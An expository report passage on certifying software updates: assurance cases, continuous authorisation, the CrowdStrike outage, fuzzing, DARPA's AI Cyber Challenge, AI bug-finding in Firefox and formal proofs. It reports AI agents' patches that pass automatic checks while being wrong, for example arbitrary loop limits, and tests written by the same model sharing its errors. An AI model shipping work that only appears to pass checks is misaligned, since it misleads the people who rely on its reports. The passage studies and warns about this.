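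The plugin removes the tedious and error-prone job of copying results into an argument, but users must still manually link results from a second model checker and the tags that will eventually connect the argument to monitoring during use. Abeywickrama and colleagues leave the monitoring, tools for handling later updates, and learned components to future work.

Regenerating an argument also reproduces any mistake in its specification. In the robot study, one property is supposed to guarantee that warning-level radiation always puts the robot into caution mode, but its formula requires only that, at some point, the robot will be in caution mode while radiation is at warning level. A controller that ignored the first warning and responded to a later one could therefore pass. The plugin would then attach a positive result to the claim after every save, and the case would look up to date.

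Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026) automate more of the translation in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*. Engineers write each requirement in restricted English, and templates turn it into a formal statement. The system sends the statement to a suitable tool, either one of two model checkers or the theorem prover Isabelle, and adds the result to the assurance case. The four case studies include a robot that removes screws and changes its behaviour when it finds a new type of screw, and a safety monitor for an underwater vehicle.

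Yan and colleagues say that the update can be fully automatic when the design changes but the requirements don't. If the requirements change, a person has to write the new ones. This division of labour is reasonable because people still decide what the system should do. However, the proofs are about models of the control software, so engineers also need evidence that the real program matches the model.

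For a retrained neural network, a similar pipeline could rerun every test and refresh every link on the day of the update. This would show which measurements had changed, but there would still be no argument that those measurements show the network behaves safely.

### Language models as authors and critics

Language models could take on some of the writing and criticism that people still do. According to *LLMs as Judges* (2025), most research in this area uses them to draft assurance cases or find defeaters. In one design, researchers express a standard argument pattern as formal rules and ask a GPT model to apply it to a particular system. *LLMs as Judges* proposes using language models to review finished cases as well, which it says no earlier approach had tried.

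Honeywell uses a language model earlier in the process to turn informal descriptions into CLEAR requirements. In slides, Varadarajan warns that the model's output is not always reliable and needs human review. The company's existing tools then check the requirements for errors, conflicts and gaps. This is sensible because a conventional program can catch many of the model's mistakes, though it can't catch a clear and consistent requirement that specifies the wrong thing.

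Language models seem more useful for finding defeaters than for drafting the case, because a bad suggestion wastes only the time needed to reject it. Rejecting many of them can still take a lot of time, and experts may not agree on which are bad. In a 2024 study, two safety experts agreed little when they reviewed defeaters from a language model. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) tries to automate the review with a classifier that scores the text of each defeater. Its two test cases are a car's adaptive cruise control and CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Newer models may well write better defeaters than those of 2024, but developers still need human judgements to check the scores against, and it is unclear whose judgements they should use when experts disagree.

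Britto (2026) raises a more serious problem in *Towards Assurance Closure in AI-Native Large-Scale Agile Software Development*. If AI agents from the same model family write the specification, the code and the tests, all three may contain the same misunderstanding. The tests will then pass, and the evidence will look stronger than it is. Under the formula for independent checks, two sources with 10% doubt each leave 1% doubt in the claim. If both would fail for the same reason, the doubt is still 10%. Britto, who works at Ericsson, proposes a system that would detect such shared errors and identify evidence that a change has made stale, but hasn't built it.

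### What ARCOS has saved

DARPA's description of ARCOS gives no measured saving of time or money. Neither does Vanderbilt ISIS's *ARCOS Tool Portal Now Open*, which announces a website for the programme's tools and data. GE's recertification figures describe the process that ARCOS was meant to improve, so they can't show how well the new tools work. A useful test would put the same software change through the old process and the ARCOS one, and count the evaluators' hours and the flaws they missed in each.

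In June 2024 Benjamin Bishop, a DARPA official who works on getting the agency's technology into use, called the capability viable and said that large technology companies had adopted some of the tools, as Judson reported for the defence news site C4ISRNET. Bishop was less sure that the tools could spread across the Pentagon, that certifying organisations would accept them, and that people without PhDs could use them. If a certifying office won't accept an automatically generated case, developers will have to write the usual documents as well, so the tools will add to their work.

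## Continuous authorisation of software updates

An ordinary authorisation to operate (ATO) covers a system largely as it stood when it was approved, so a major change can require another review. Under continuous authorisation, an official approves the process that produces the updates. A team can then release any update that passes the checks in that process without seeking approval again.

The Department of Defense's memorandum *Continuous Authorization To Operate (cATO)* (2022) sets three conditions for continuous authorisation. The people responsible for a system must monitor all its security controls continuously, respond to attacks in real time or close to it, and build the software in a pipeline that follows an approved design. A pipeline is the series of automated steps that turns a programmer's change into running software. The authorisation has no expiry date, but the department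 can revoke it, for example after a security incident caused by poor practice. The system then returns to its ordinary ATO.

Continuous authorisation saves time on updates but doesn't shorten the wait for a system's first approval. The Department of Defense's draft *DevSecOps Continuous Authority to Operate Evaluation Criteria* (December 2023) requires a team to hold a current authority to operate (ATO) with no "High" or "Very High" findings before applying for continuous authorisation. A new system therefore goes through the usual approval and then a second one, from the department's chief information security officer.

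### One change on its way to users

Suppose a team maintains a web application for ordering spare parts. A programmer adds an open-source library that reads spreadsheets, and commits the change, which means saving it to the team's shared code. A typical pipeline then works like this:

1. A build server compiles the code and packages it with everything it needs to run.
2. A tool writes a software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of every component in the package. It includes the spreadsheet library and any other libraries which that library uses.
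3. A scanner compares the list with public records of known vulnerabilities. Other tools look for insecure code and settings, such as a password left in a configuration file.
4. The pipeline runs the team's tests, and perhaps a fuzzer, which tries very many generated inputs.
5. The pipeline signs a record of the source code that went in, the steps that ran and the package that came out. Anyone can later use the record to check that nobody has altered the package.
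6. A gate compares the results with limits that the official approved in advance. If the limit is "no known critical vulnerabilities" and the new library has one, the gate stays closed.
7. If the gate opens, the pipeline installs the update on a small share of machines, and then on larger groups.
8. Monitoring tools watch those machines for crashes, errors and signs of attack.
9. If something goes wrong, the team rolls back, which means reinstalling the previous version.

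The SBOM remains useful after the release. Under the draft criteria, teams are to keep an archive of these lists and explain how they check them against newly published vulnerabilities. If somebody reports a flaw in the spreadsheet library next month, the team can search the archive for every product that contains it.

When the code changes again, the pipeline repeats all the automated steps, so people have little to redo. But an attacker who controls the pipeline could sign and release anything. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (Instruction 8430.01, 2026) therefore requires the department's organisations to authorise, monitor and protect the pipelines as critical infrastructure. It took effect on 8 September 2026 and also requires SBOMs, verifiable build records and a means of rollback or recovery for nearly all the department's software.

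### What the authorising official still does

The official remains accountable for the risk. ATARC's *Continuous Authorization to Operate (cATO) Implementation Playbook* (2025), from a forum for government and industry technologists, says that officials should be able to see security information on demand, ideally on a dashboard. The U.S. Army's *Army Transition to Continuous Authority to Operate* (2024) has officials approve the thresholds used for comparison with the data on the dashboard. If a problem exceeds the agreed thresholds, the department's draft criteria allow security staff to start a review, and the system may lose its permission to operate as a result.

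Some checks happen on a fixed schedule. Under the draft criteria, a qualified outside team must try to break into the system within 90 days and then once a year. Controls that a computer can't monitor might be checked manually once a year. *Ongoing Authorization*, a playbook by the contractor Rise8, recommends that officials also meet the team every quarter, review new applications and penetration-test results, and formally renew their acceptance of the risk.

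A team that releases an update every working day would ship about 65 between two quarterly meetings, so the official can't judge each one, only whether the process is working. The quarterly meeting seems a sensible addition, because a permission without an expiry date gives a busy official no deadline for reviewing it again.

### The US schemes in late 2026

Katie Arrington, then the Pentagon's acting chief information officer, created the Software Fast Track with a memo on 24 April 2025. The Department of Defense's *Software Fast Track Initiative* (2025) describes a 90-day sprint to develop a framework and a plan. DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon program to speed up software acquisition set to launch* reports that Arrington expected outside assessors to rate a vendor on 12 risk characteristics and certify its SBOM, and a language model to look for anomalies and bad source code. A vendor with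 a clean result would get a provisional ATO. Arrington hoped that within a year ATOs would be "something I never hear about again."

By December 2025 the department had collected more than 400 responses from industry and was turning the sprint into a permanent programme. GovCIO Media & Research's *Pentagon SWFT Responses Back Shift to Continuous Software Authorization* reports that companies said nobody could handle the volume of SBOM data without automation and that older systems would struggle to meet the requirements. It also reports a shortage of assessors with the time and security clearances to examine classified software. Arrington had said in August that the department had shut down 84 redundant systems, but that figure doesn't measure whether approval became faster.

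Her successor, Kirsten Davies, was still promising to overhaul the ATO process in June 2026, with changes due later in the year, according to MeriTalk's *DOD CIO Signals More Enterprise Tech Deals Following $9.7B Dell Agreement*. On this evidence, the Fast Track had produced a plan and a set of requirements, but its effect on waiting times is unknown because none of these accounts gives the number of products approved or how long they waited.

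The Army's Project Gatekeeper lets vendors submit code for AI-assisted checks in an isolated environment (Lawrence, 2026, *Army to launch Project Gatekeeper*). Vendors bring their own access to commercial AI models, and the platform generates documents for the ATO decision, which an official still makes (MeriTalk, *Army’s Project Gatekeeper Aims to Speed AI-Assisted Software Approval*). The Army launched Gatekeeper on 23 October 2026. It says that evaluations that took some vendors six to eight months or longer can now take minutes (MeriTalk, *Army Launches Project Gatekeeper to Speed Commercial Software Cyber Reviews*).

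Defense Unicorns (2026), a company that delivers software to the military, similarly claims that a platform it developed with an Army research centre can cut the ATO timeline from 18 months to "as little as 2 weeks". The claim compares the slow end of the company's own estimate for an ordinary ATO (12 to 18 months) with the best case on its platform.

Neither claim compares measured approval times before and after. The Army's figure covers the technical evaluation but not the official's decision. If an ATO takes 12 months and evaluation takes 7 of them, an instant evaluation still leaves a 5-month wait. A fair comparison would count the days from submission to signature for every applicant, including those who gave up.

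Reciprocity has advanced mostly in written policy. In a memo of 22 July 2026, Army Secretary Dan Driscoll ordered the Army's cybersecurity organisations to adopt continuous authorisation and accept reciprocity with one another, as MeriTalk's *Army Overhauls Software Acquisition to Speed Delivery* reports. Instruction 8430.01 extends reciprocity across the services by requiring software factories, the organisations that run shared pipelines, to produce standard machine-readable evidence, and officials elsewhere to accept it instead of ordering a repeat assessment.

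Reusing authorisation evidence could save a lot of work, because software often moves from one authorised system to another. For example, a software factory called The Forge builds software for Navy ships, each of which has its own authorisation to operate (ATO). But the risk also depends on where the software runs. A fault that is a nuisance in an office could be dangerous on a ship, so the official authorising the second system may be able to reuse the evidence but still need to consider the decision separately.

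### What a gate can and can't check

| Check | What a pass shows | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Component list and scan | The scanner found no known vulnerability above the limit | A flaw that nobody has published |
| Configuration check | The settings match the approved ones | The approved settings may not suit the job |
| Signed build record | The package came from this source code through this pipeline | The source code may contain a mistake |
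| Automated tests | The program gave the expected results in the tested cases | Other cases, or the expectations themselves |

These checks are good at finding the faults they were designed for, and computers can repeat them on every update, but they can't find a mistake in the requirements, such as a wrong dose in the infusion pump's specification.

The pipeline can confirm that a new version of a language model came from the vendor, that nobody has altered the file, and that the software around it has no known vulnerabilities. A model could pass all these checks and still give worse answers than the previous version. Instruction 8430.01 partly addresses this by requiring measurable performance benchmarks for each AI-enabled capability. Teams must verify that results are satisfactory before deployment and keep monitoring them in use. A gate can then block a model that scores below the minimum,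 but people still have to choose test questions that resemble the real work.

### The CrowdStrike failure

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that had passed an automated check. The update sent more than 8 million Windows computers into reboot loops, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

CrowdStrike's Falcon product runs a program called a sensor on each computer. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes two kinds of update to it. New versions of the sensor contain code and go through extensive testing, including Microsoft's certification tests. Content files, which CrowdStrike classes as configuration data, contain patterns for the sensor to look for, and the company sends them out separately so that it can respond quickly to new attacks. The certification tests use the content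 files that are current at the time, so they can't cover later ones.

In February 2024 CrowdStrike introduced a type of pattern with 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This did no harm at first because the early patterns had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the last field, so the sensor never needed the missing value. The company's 12 automated test cases also had a wildcard there.

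One of two new patterns that CrowdStrike released on 19 July required a real comparison in the 21st field. CrowdStrike's validator, a program that checks content files before release, passed the pattern because it matched a definition that listed 21 inputs. On customers' computers, the sensor's list held only 20 values, so when the sensor tried to read a 21st, it read past the end of the list and crashed. Windows crashed too, because part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system.

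TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* quotes the company's earlier explanation that it released the update on the basis of tests from March, trust in the validator, and the success of previous releases. But those tests and releases had never used the 21st field, so they were no evidence about this update. An official looking at a dashboard that morning could have seen a long run of successful releases.

The update spread so widely because CrowdStrike didn't release this kind of content in stages. The company now tests such updates on a small group, then releases them to successively larger groups. It watches for problems between stages and can roll an update back. Customers can also now choose when and where to install these updates.

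A staged release would have limited the damage, though it would not have prevented the fault. If the first group had contained 1% of the affected machines, about 80,000 would have crashed instead of 8 million. The problem would have been obvious, because machines crashed as soon as Windows sent the sensor a relevant notification. Rollback would have stopped the spread, but a computer that keeps restarting may be unable to download the repair. It took until 29 July for about 99% of the Windows sensors to come back online.

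Releasing a security product's updates in stages makes the last group wait longest for protection against a new attack. Staged release also works best for failures that are easy to see. A language model that starts giving slightly worse advice doesn't crash, so a team will notice during the early stages only if somebody is measuring the quality of the answers.

### Human review when AI writes the code

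The Pentagon's guidance site Code.mil says that generative AI shifts developers from creators to reviewers. Some people therefore expect human review to become the bottleneck. Suppose a team makes 20 changes a day and a colleague spends half an hour reviewing each one, or 10 hours in total. If AI raises the output to 100 changes, review takes 50 hours a day, enough to occupy six people full time.

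Instruction 8430.01 treats AI-generated code as "unverified input" and holds developers fully accountable for it. At a minimum, a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to a security- or safety-critical function. If 10 of the 100 changes are critical, those reviews take 5 hours a day, which the team can manage.

Another paragraph could bring back much of the work. It requires all AI-generated code to get the same or similar review as code that people write, including explicit checks for logical errors and subtle bugs, but doesn't specify who or what must do the review. If people must do it, the team is back to 50 hours. If a second AI model may do it, the team can keep up, but both models may share the misunderstanding that Britto warns about.

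The bottleneck is therefore real wherever a person must understand every change, though its size depends on how the department interprets its rule. Worse than delays, reviewers who fall behind may start approving changes they have barely read. A gate can confirm that a named person approved a change, but not that the person understood it.

Somebody must also decide which changes are critical. CrowdStrike treated its content file as configuration data and gave it fewer checks than code, even though the sensor that read it could crash the whole computer. Teams would be safer if they sorted changes by the worst damage each could do, regardless of file type.

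## Automated testing and bug finding

All 12 of CrowdStrike's automated test cases had a wildcard in the field that later crashed millions of computers. A tool that filled the fields with random values would probably have found the fault quickly. Such tools can produce thousands of tests an hour, but a test without an expected answer detects only behavior that would be wrong in any program, mainly crashes.

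### Tests from written requirements

Honeywell's Text2Test, one of the DesCert tools, generates tests from requirements written in CLEAR. Varadarajan's slides apply it to the thermostat. Besides turning the heating on when the room gets too cold, the thermostat must turn it off when the room gets too warm, and show a white display while the heating is off. As Shankar and colleagues describe it, the tool does the following:

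1. It turns the requirements into a diagram of operations, such as "greater than" or "choose between two values".
2. It takes one operation and looks up the cases that a test must cover, such as values close to a boundary.
3. It works backwards through the diagram to find program inputs that produce the case, and forwards to find an output where the result will show.
4. It records the inputs and the expected output as a test, and moves on to the next case.

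One of the resulting tests has two steps:

| Step | Room temperature (°F) | Set point (°F) | Expected display value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up | 66.989 | 75 | Any |
| Test | 61.509 | 60 | 1 |

The set-up step makes the room too cold, so the heating comes on. In the next step the room is too warm, so the heating should go off and the display should show 1, presumably the code for white.

Whether a test catches a bug can depend on the values it uses. Suppose the output should be x if a condition is true and y otherwise, but the programmer writes x in both branches. A test in which x and y are equal will still pass, so Text2Test gives them different values.

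Requirements-based tests take their expected results from the requirements, so they can catch wrong behaviour that doesn't cause a crash. But any mistake in the requirements carries over into the tests. After a code change, a team can rerun the same tests automatically and needs new ones only where the requirements have changed.

### Fuzzing

A fuzzer needs no requirements. To test a video player, it would:

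1. start with a few valid video files;
2. pick one and change it at random, for example by flipping bits or deleting a piece;
3. run the player on the changed file and record which branches of the code it reaches;
4. keep the file for further changes if it reached new code, and otherwise discard it;
5. go back to step 2.

The fuzzer has no reference for what the video should look like, so it checks for crashes. Engineers usually add sanitizers, extra checks that stop the program when it makes an error that might not cause a crash, such as reading past the end of a list. Each sanitizer detects only certain kinds of error, and none would detect a thermostat showing the wrong colour unless a programmer had written a check for it.

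Random changes to an input rarely satisfy a strict condition. If the program continues only when four bytes match one particular value, a fuzzer that tries 1,000 random inputs a second needs about 50 days on average to find a match.

### Symbolic execution

Symbolic execution handles such conditions by treating the input as an unknown, like x in algebra. Suppose a program crashes if x is greater than 10 and 3x + 7 equals 100. The tool would:

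1. run the program with x = 0 and record the path condition, the facts about x that sent the program down this path (here, x ≤ 10);
2. reverse that condition and ask a constraint solver, a program that solves such puzzles, for a value of x above 10, such as 11;
3. run the program with x = 11 and record the new path condition, x > 10 and 3x + 7 ≠ 100;
4. reverse the second part and get x = 31, which crashes the program.

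This tool also detects only crashes unless someone specifies what else counts as a failure. If programmers write an assertion, such as "the dose never exceeds 10", the solver can look for an input that follows a given path and violates it. If there is none, the assertion holds for every input that follows that path, which no single test could show. But a program can have too many paths to check, since thirty independent branches give more than a billion. Conditions that involve encryption can also be too hard for the solver.

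### When to stop

Fuzzing can go on forever, so a team needs a stopping rule. One option is the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next input will show new behaviour:

P(new behaviour) ≈ behaviours seen exactly once / inputs run

This works because a randomly chosen input, had it come last, would have shown something new only if no other input had shown the same behaviour.

Suppose a fuzzer has run a million inputs and seen 2,000 different paths through the code, 50 of them exactly once. The estimated chance that the next input takes a new path is 50 in a million, or 1 in 20,000. At 1,000 inputs a second, a new path should turn up about every 20 seconds, so it is too early to stop. If the fuzzer has run 100 million inputs and seen only 5 paths exactly once, the chance is 1 in 20 million and the expected wait is about five and a half hours. The team might reasonably stop there.

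A new path may contain no bug, and a path that has already been tested may still have one that only certain values trigger. The estimate also assumes that the next input comes from the same source as the earlier ones. That is only roughly true for a fuzzer, which changes how it chooses inputs as it learns, and it can be completely false for inputs from users and attackers.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. The flaw appears only when one frame contains 65,536 slices, the sections into which the format divides a picture. Real videos use a handful, and fuzzers and human reviewers had missed the flaw for 16 years. If a fuzzer almost never builds such a frame, a tiny estimate of its chance of finding anything new could be correct, but an attacker who knows about the flaw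 will send that frame every time.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA held a competition for systems that find and repair vulnerabilities without human help. In the final, whose results it announced in August 2025, seven teams' systems ran for about 143 hours on 53 challenges based on real open-source projects. The organisers had planted 63 vulnerabilities. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study by competitors and organisers, reports that each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. In 32 of the 48 scored challenges, the systems examined a single change to a program, much as a certifier would examine an update. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's account, gives time limits of 6 and 12 hours. Teams earned points for inputs that triggered a flaw, and up to three times as many for patches.

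The systems together found 54 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They submitted patches in 45 minutes on average. They also found real vulnerabilities that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the teams found another 83 vulnerabilities in real software during a bonus round that ended in March 2026.

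DARPA puts the cost at about $152 per competition task, but Carney's slides in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge* define this as the cost of one success of any kind, including a correct judgement on somebody else's bug report. The slides give total spending of $359,000, which implies about 2,360 successes, yet Zhang and colleagues list only 590 submissions, right or wrong, after removing duplicates. The $152 figure therefore probably counts duplicates, and one system alone sent more than 1,200 proofs of the same vulnerability. Team Atlanta, the winner, spent about $103,000 and submitted 31 correct patches. This works out to roughly $3,300 per patch, including the cost of finding the flaws, which is still cheap but more than 20 times DARPA's figure.

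Zhang and colleagues also tested how many of the 63 planted vulnerabilities ordinary fuzzing could find. In laboratory conditions it found 34, with 30 of the 40 in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where inputs often had to follow stricter formats. The competitors found 22 that fuzzing had missed, 15 of them in challenges focused on a single code change. Language models helped because they could analyze the changed code and identify what input would reach it. Only Team Atlanta combined its fuzzers with symbolic execution.

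The patches were less reliable. Zhang and colleagues gave two AI coding agents the flaws and the inputs that triggered them, then checked automatically whether each patched program compiled, no longer crashed on those inputs and passed the project's tests. Experts who read the patches that passed found that 38% of one agent's and 46% of the other's were wrong. One patch stopped an image library from crashing but gave some pixels the wrong colour. Others stopped an infinite loop by adding an arbitrary limit instead of correcting the cause.

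In the competition, 16% and 21% of the top two teams' patches were wrong. Newer models may do better than these 2025 systems, but a release pipeline that relied on the same automatic checks would still let wrong patches through, because a patch can stop a crash without making the program behave correctly.

### What frontier models found in 2026

The best evidence comes from the web browser Firefox, which its developers and outside researchers had fuzzed for years. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes how Mozilla's engineers directed Anthropic's model to one part of the code at a time and asked it to find a bug and build a test case that demonstrated it. Firefox 150 fixed 271 bugs the model had found, and Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity. Counting bugs from all sources, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30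 in a typical month of 2025.

One of the published Firefox bugs was 20 years old. Another appeared only when a web page contained a table with more than 65,535 rows, and fuzzers had missed it for years. Firefox has several layers of defence, so an attacker usually has to combine several flaws to take over a computer.

Anthropic reports similar results on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. A thousand runs cost less than $20,000 in total and found several dozen problems, including a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Anthropic has an obvious interest in making its model look powerful, but Mozilla's fixes are good outside evidence for the general claim. False alarms were rare when a sanitizer could confirm the error. All 112 bugs that Carlini and colleagues had sent Mozilla from an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, were real.

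### What a clean result is worth

A search that finds no bugs is good evidence that few remain only if it would probably have found some had there been many. Suppose a program contains 20 serious flaws and a tool has a 1% chance of finding each one. If the detections are independent, the tool will find nothing 82% of the time, so a clean result means very little. With a 10% chance for each flaw, it will find nothing only 12% of the time.

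Certifiers can estimate a tool's detection rate by planting flaws, as DARPA did, but planted flaws may be easier to find than those that have survived years of testing. Finishing one search also doesn't show that few flaws remain. Opus 4.6 found 22 bugs in Firefox 148, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, and the next model, Mythos, found 271 two versions later.

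Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, says that the defects are "finite" and that defenders can "finally find them all". That may be true of a version that never changes, but programmers keep adding new bugs as they update Firefox. Mozilla's engineers are more cautious than Holley. They say they haven't yet found all the existing bugs, and they plan to have models scan each new patch as well.

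### How cheap bug finding affects certificates

Cheap bug finding lets certifiers search every release. If searching a new version costs $20,000, as it did for OpenBSD, it adds little to the cost of a review anywhere near GE's $5 million.

A certificate can lose its value even when the software doesn't change. If an agency had approved Firefox in March 2026, its approved version would have lacked fixes for hundreds of security bugs by May. If each update needs its own approval, finding bugs faster lengthens the queue of updates waiting for it.

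Waiting in that queue has also become more dangerous, because models have become much better at attacking known flaws. Carlini and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview to write attacks on flaws that Mozilla had already fixed in Firefox's JavaScript engine. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks. These attacks worked against the engine alone, without the browser's other defences.

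Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more in the long run but accept that attackers may gain first. When they wrote in April 2026, developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found. Repairs require people as well as computing time, and more than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort.

Approval of software that strangers can reach over a network may therefore mean little after a few months unless the search for flaws continues and fixes follow quickly. A controller on an isolated network is at less risk because many of these flaws require deliberately crafted input, which attackers have fewer ways to deliver.

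### Tests by the model that wrote the code

In the bug hunts at Mozilla and Anthropic, a sanitizer confirmed the memory errors independently of the language model, which was a useful safeguard. A model that writes ordinary tests must also determine the correct result for each one. If the same model wrote the code, Britto warns, the code and the tests may contain the same misunderstanding.

Suppose a hospital asks for a monitor that alerts a nurse after three failed readings, meaning three in a row. A model implements this as three in total, generating a counter that never resets and a test that expects an alert after three failures with good readings in between. The program passes, and the tests could even reach full MC/DC.

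Neither Mozilla nor Zhang and colleagues measured how often a model's tests miss its own errors. The closest figures are the 38% and 46% of patches that were wrong despite passing every automatic check. In that experiment, the agents wrote the patches and the tests came from the projects. Tests written by the same agents might have missed more faulty patches, but it is unclear how many.

Teams can reduce this risk by taking the expected answer from another source. For an update that should leave behaviour unchanged, a team can run the old and new versions on the same inputs and investigate every difference. For new behaviour, a person can review the requirements before a conventional tool such as Text2Test generates tests from them. The reviewer may then notice that "three failed readings" is ambiguous before anyone writes the code.

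## Formal proof of conventional software, by people and by AI

Formal verification produces a mathematical proof, checkable by computer, that covers every input the specification permits, whereas tests cover only the inputs tried. For decades, formal verification was too expensive for most software. AI systems can now write many of the proofs, but people still have the harder job of deciding what to prove. These methods apply to ordinary code, and proofs about neural networks need different tools.

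### How a proof about a program works

A program can find the largest number in a list by storing the first number as m, going through the rest, and replacing m whenever it finds a larger one. Its specification has a precondition, which the input must satisfy, and a postcondition, which the result must satisfy. The precondition is that the list isn't empty. The postcondition is that m is in the list and no number in the list is larger.

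Nobody can test every list, so the proof relies on an invariant, a statement that stays true each time the program goes round the loop. Here the invariant is "m is the largest number read so far". The proof has three steps:

1. After the program reads the first number, the invariant holds because m is that number.
2. Suppose the invariant holds and the program reads another number, x. If x is larger than m, the program stores x, which is now the largest so far. Otherwise m is still the largest. The invariant holds either way.
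3. When the loop ends, the program has read the whole list, so m is the largest number in it.

These few lines cover lists of every length. In a real program, the invariant can be much harder to find, especially if several parts change the same data at once.

Engineers write such arguments as proof scripts for a theorem prover such as Isabelle, Lean or Coq (recently renamed Rocq). Each command, called a tactic, takes one step, such as splitting a claim into cases or applying a lemma (a smaller result with its own proof). The prover carries out the command and shows what remains to be proved. Yao's MIT thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), explains that each of these provers has a small logical kernel that checks every step. If the kernel is correct, it will reject any wrong proof, so a certifier needn't trust the proof's author.

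Tools such as Dafny, and Verus for Rust, require less writing. Programmers add the specification and invariants to the code, and a constraint solver looks for the proof. But the solver can fail to prove a true claim. *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (Antoneac, Lucanu and Gavrilut, 2026) describes how Verus's solver may fail to use an invariant because the programmer hasn't marked when to apply it.

### Why the specification matters so much

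Suppose the specification for a sorting routine requires only that the output be in order. A routine that always returns an empty list meets it, because an empty list has nothing out of order. A proof that the routine meets the specification would be short and valid, but useless, because the routine doesn't sort its input.

Adding "the output contains the same items as the input" rules out the empty list. But if this means only that every item in each list appears somewhere in the other, the routine could still turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3. The specification has to say that each item appears the same number of times in both lists.

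The same problem appears in real software. Users of Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, reported that some histograms ran off the top of the plot. *SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI repairs to real bugs, gives a formal specification for the fix. It requires every point to lie inside the plot's bounding box and each of the four sides to touch a point. Without the second requirement, a box that was far too large would satisfy the specification, and the histogram might shrink to a dot.

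The kernel has checked the proof, but a reviewer still has to read the specification and consider whether a program that does too little, or does the wrong thing, could satisfy it.

### What proof by hand costs and buys

The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls what every other program may do). In 2009 its developers completed a proof in Isabelle that its C code meets its specification. They later extended the proof to cover confidentiality and integrity.

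Sources agree that the original proof took about 20 person-years but give different figures for its size. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives about 10,000 lines of C and over 100,000 lines of proof. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives 8,700 lines of C, 600 lines of assembly code and roughly 200,000 lines of proof. The larger proof figure is the better measure of the whole job because it matches what the developers reported in 2009, which included libraries and generated proofs. That is about 23 lines of proof for each line of C. At 20 person-years, the team verified about 435 lines of C per person per year, or about two per working day.

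DARPA tested the benefit in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which began in 2012. Teams rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter and of Boeing's unmanned Little Bird helicopter, using seL4 and other components with proofs. A red team of professional attackers hired by DARPA easily took over the original quadcopter but failed against the rebuilt one, even with its source code. On the helicopter, the red team started with control of a part of the computer that ran a camera but could not reach the flight controls from there.

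This is good evidence that the approach works, though six weeks of failed attacks don't prove that no attack exists. HACMS also changed several things at once. Its engineers separated the flight controls from the less trustworthy software, which would have brought some of the improvement even without a proof. The proof showed that the kernel would enforce the separation. This is encouraging for certification because a team can prove a small core and leave much of the surrounding code unproved.

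Aviation regulators accept proof through DO-333, the formal methods supplement published with DO-178C in 2011. Developers may use formal analysis instead of some of the tests and reviews that DO-178C otherwise requires. They must justify that the method is sound, meaning that it never reports a false property as true, and that the assumptions behind the analysis hold. MC/DC is measured from test runs, so where proof replaces testing, developers show in other ways that the requirements are complete and that the code does nothing unintended. They still have to test on the actual hardware, because a proof about source code doesn't show how the finished program behaves on the aircraft's processor.

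DO-333 doesn't make a 20-person-year proof any cheaper. It does mean that if proofs become cheap, aviation already has a place for them.

### AI proofs of statements that people supply

AI systems can search for a proof of a given statement, or write the statement as well. Most published results are on the first task, and they have improved quickly.

VeruSAGE, a 2025 benchmark, has 849 proof tasks from eight open-source Rust projects. Antoneac and colleagues report that the best combination of model and agent solved over 80% of them. The models tested included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

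Two studies in early 2026 attempted proofs about seL4. Zhang and colleagues trained AutoReal, a model small enough to run on an organisation's own computers, which matters if the code is secret. It proved 341 of 660 theorems (51.67%) with up to 256 attempts at each, and 37% with 5 attempts.

For each theorem, the researchers gave AutoReal the definitions and lemmas that the human proof had used. On a subset of 105 theorems, it proved 54% with this help and 23% without it. The 341 proofs it found overall were short, with a total of 670 steps, or about two each.

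He and colleagues reached up to 77.6% on a different set of seL4 theorems, by searching one step at a time:

1. Isabelle shows what remains to be proved.
2. A small model, trained on other seL4 proofs, suggests 128 possible next steps.
3. Isabelle tries them. A conventional program attempts to repair those that fail, for example by replacing a lemma name that doesn't exist with the most similar real one.
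4. Other tools look for counterexamples and duplicates, so that the search doesn't waste time on a claim that is false or that it has already reached.
5. The search continues from the most promising positions.
6. If it runs out of attempts, Sledgehammer, an older automatic prover that comes with Isabelle, tries to finish the best partial proofs.

Sledgehammer alone proved 40.3% of the theorems, so more than half of the full system's success was within reach of a tool that uses no language model. The combined system was still a large improvement. (The study's own list of failures implies a rate of about 76%, slightly below the headline.)

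The model was often wrong, and in the searches that failed, about three fifths of the errors Isabelle reported came from references to lemmas, methods or constants that don't exist. An invented reference could mislead a reviewer of a written safety argument, but here it only wasted some computing time.

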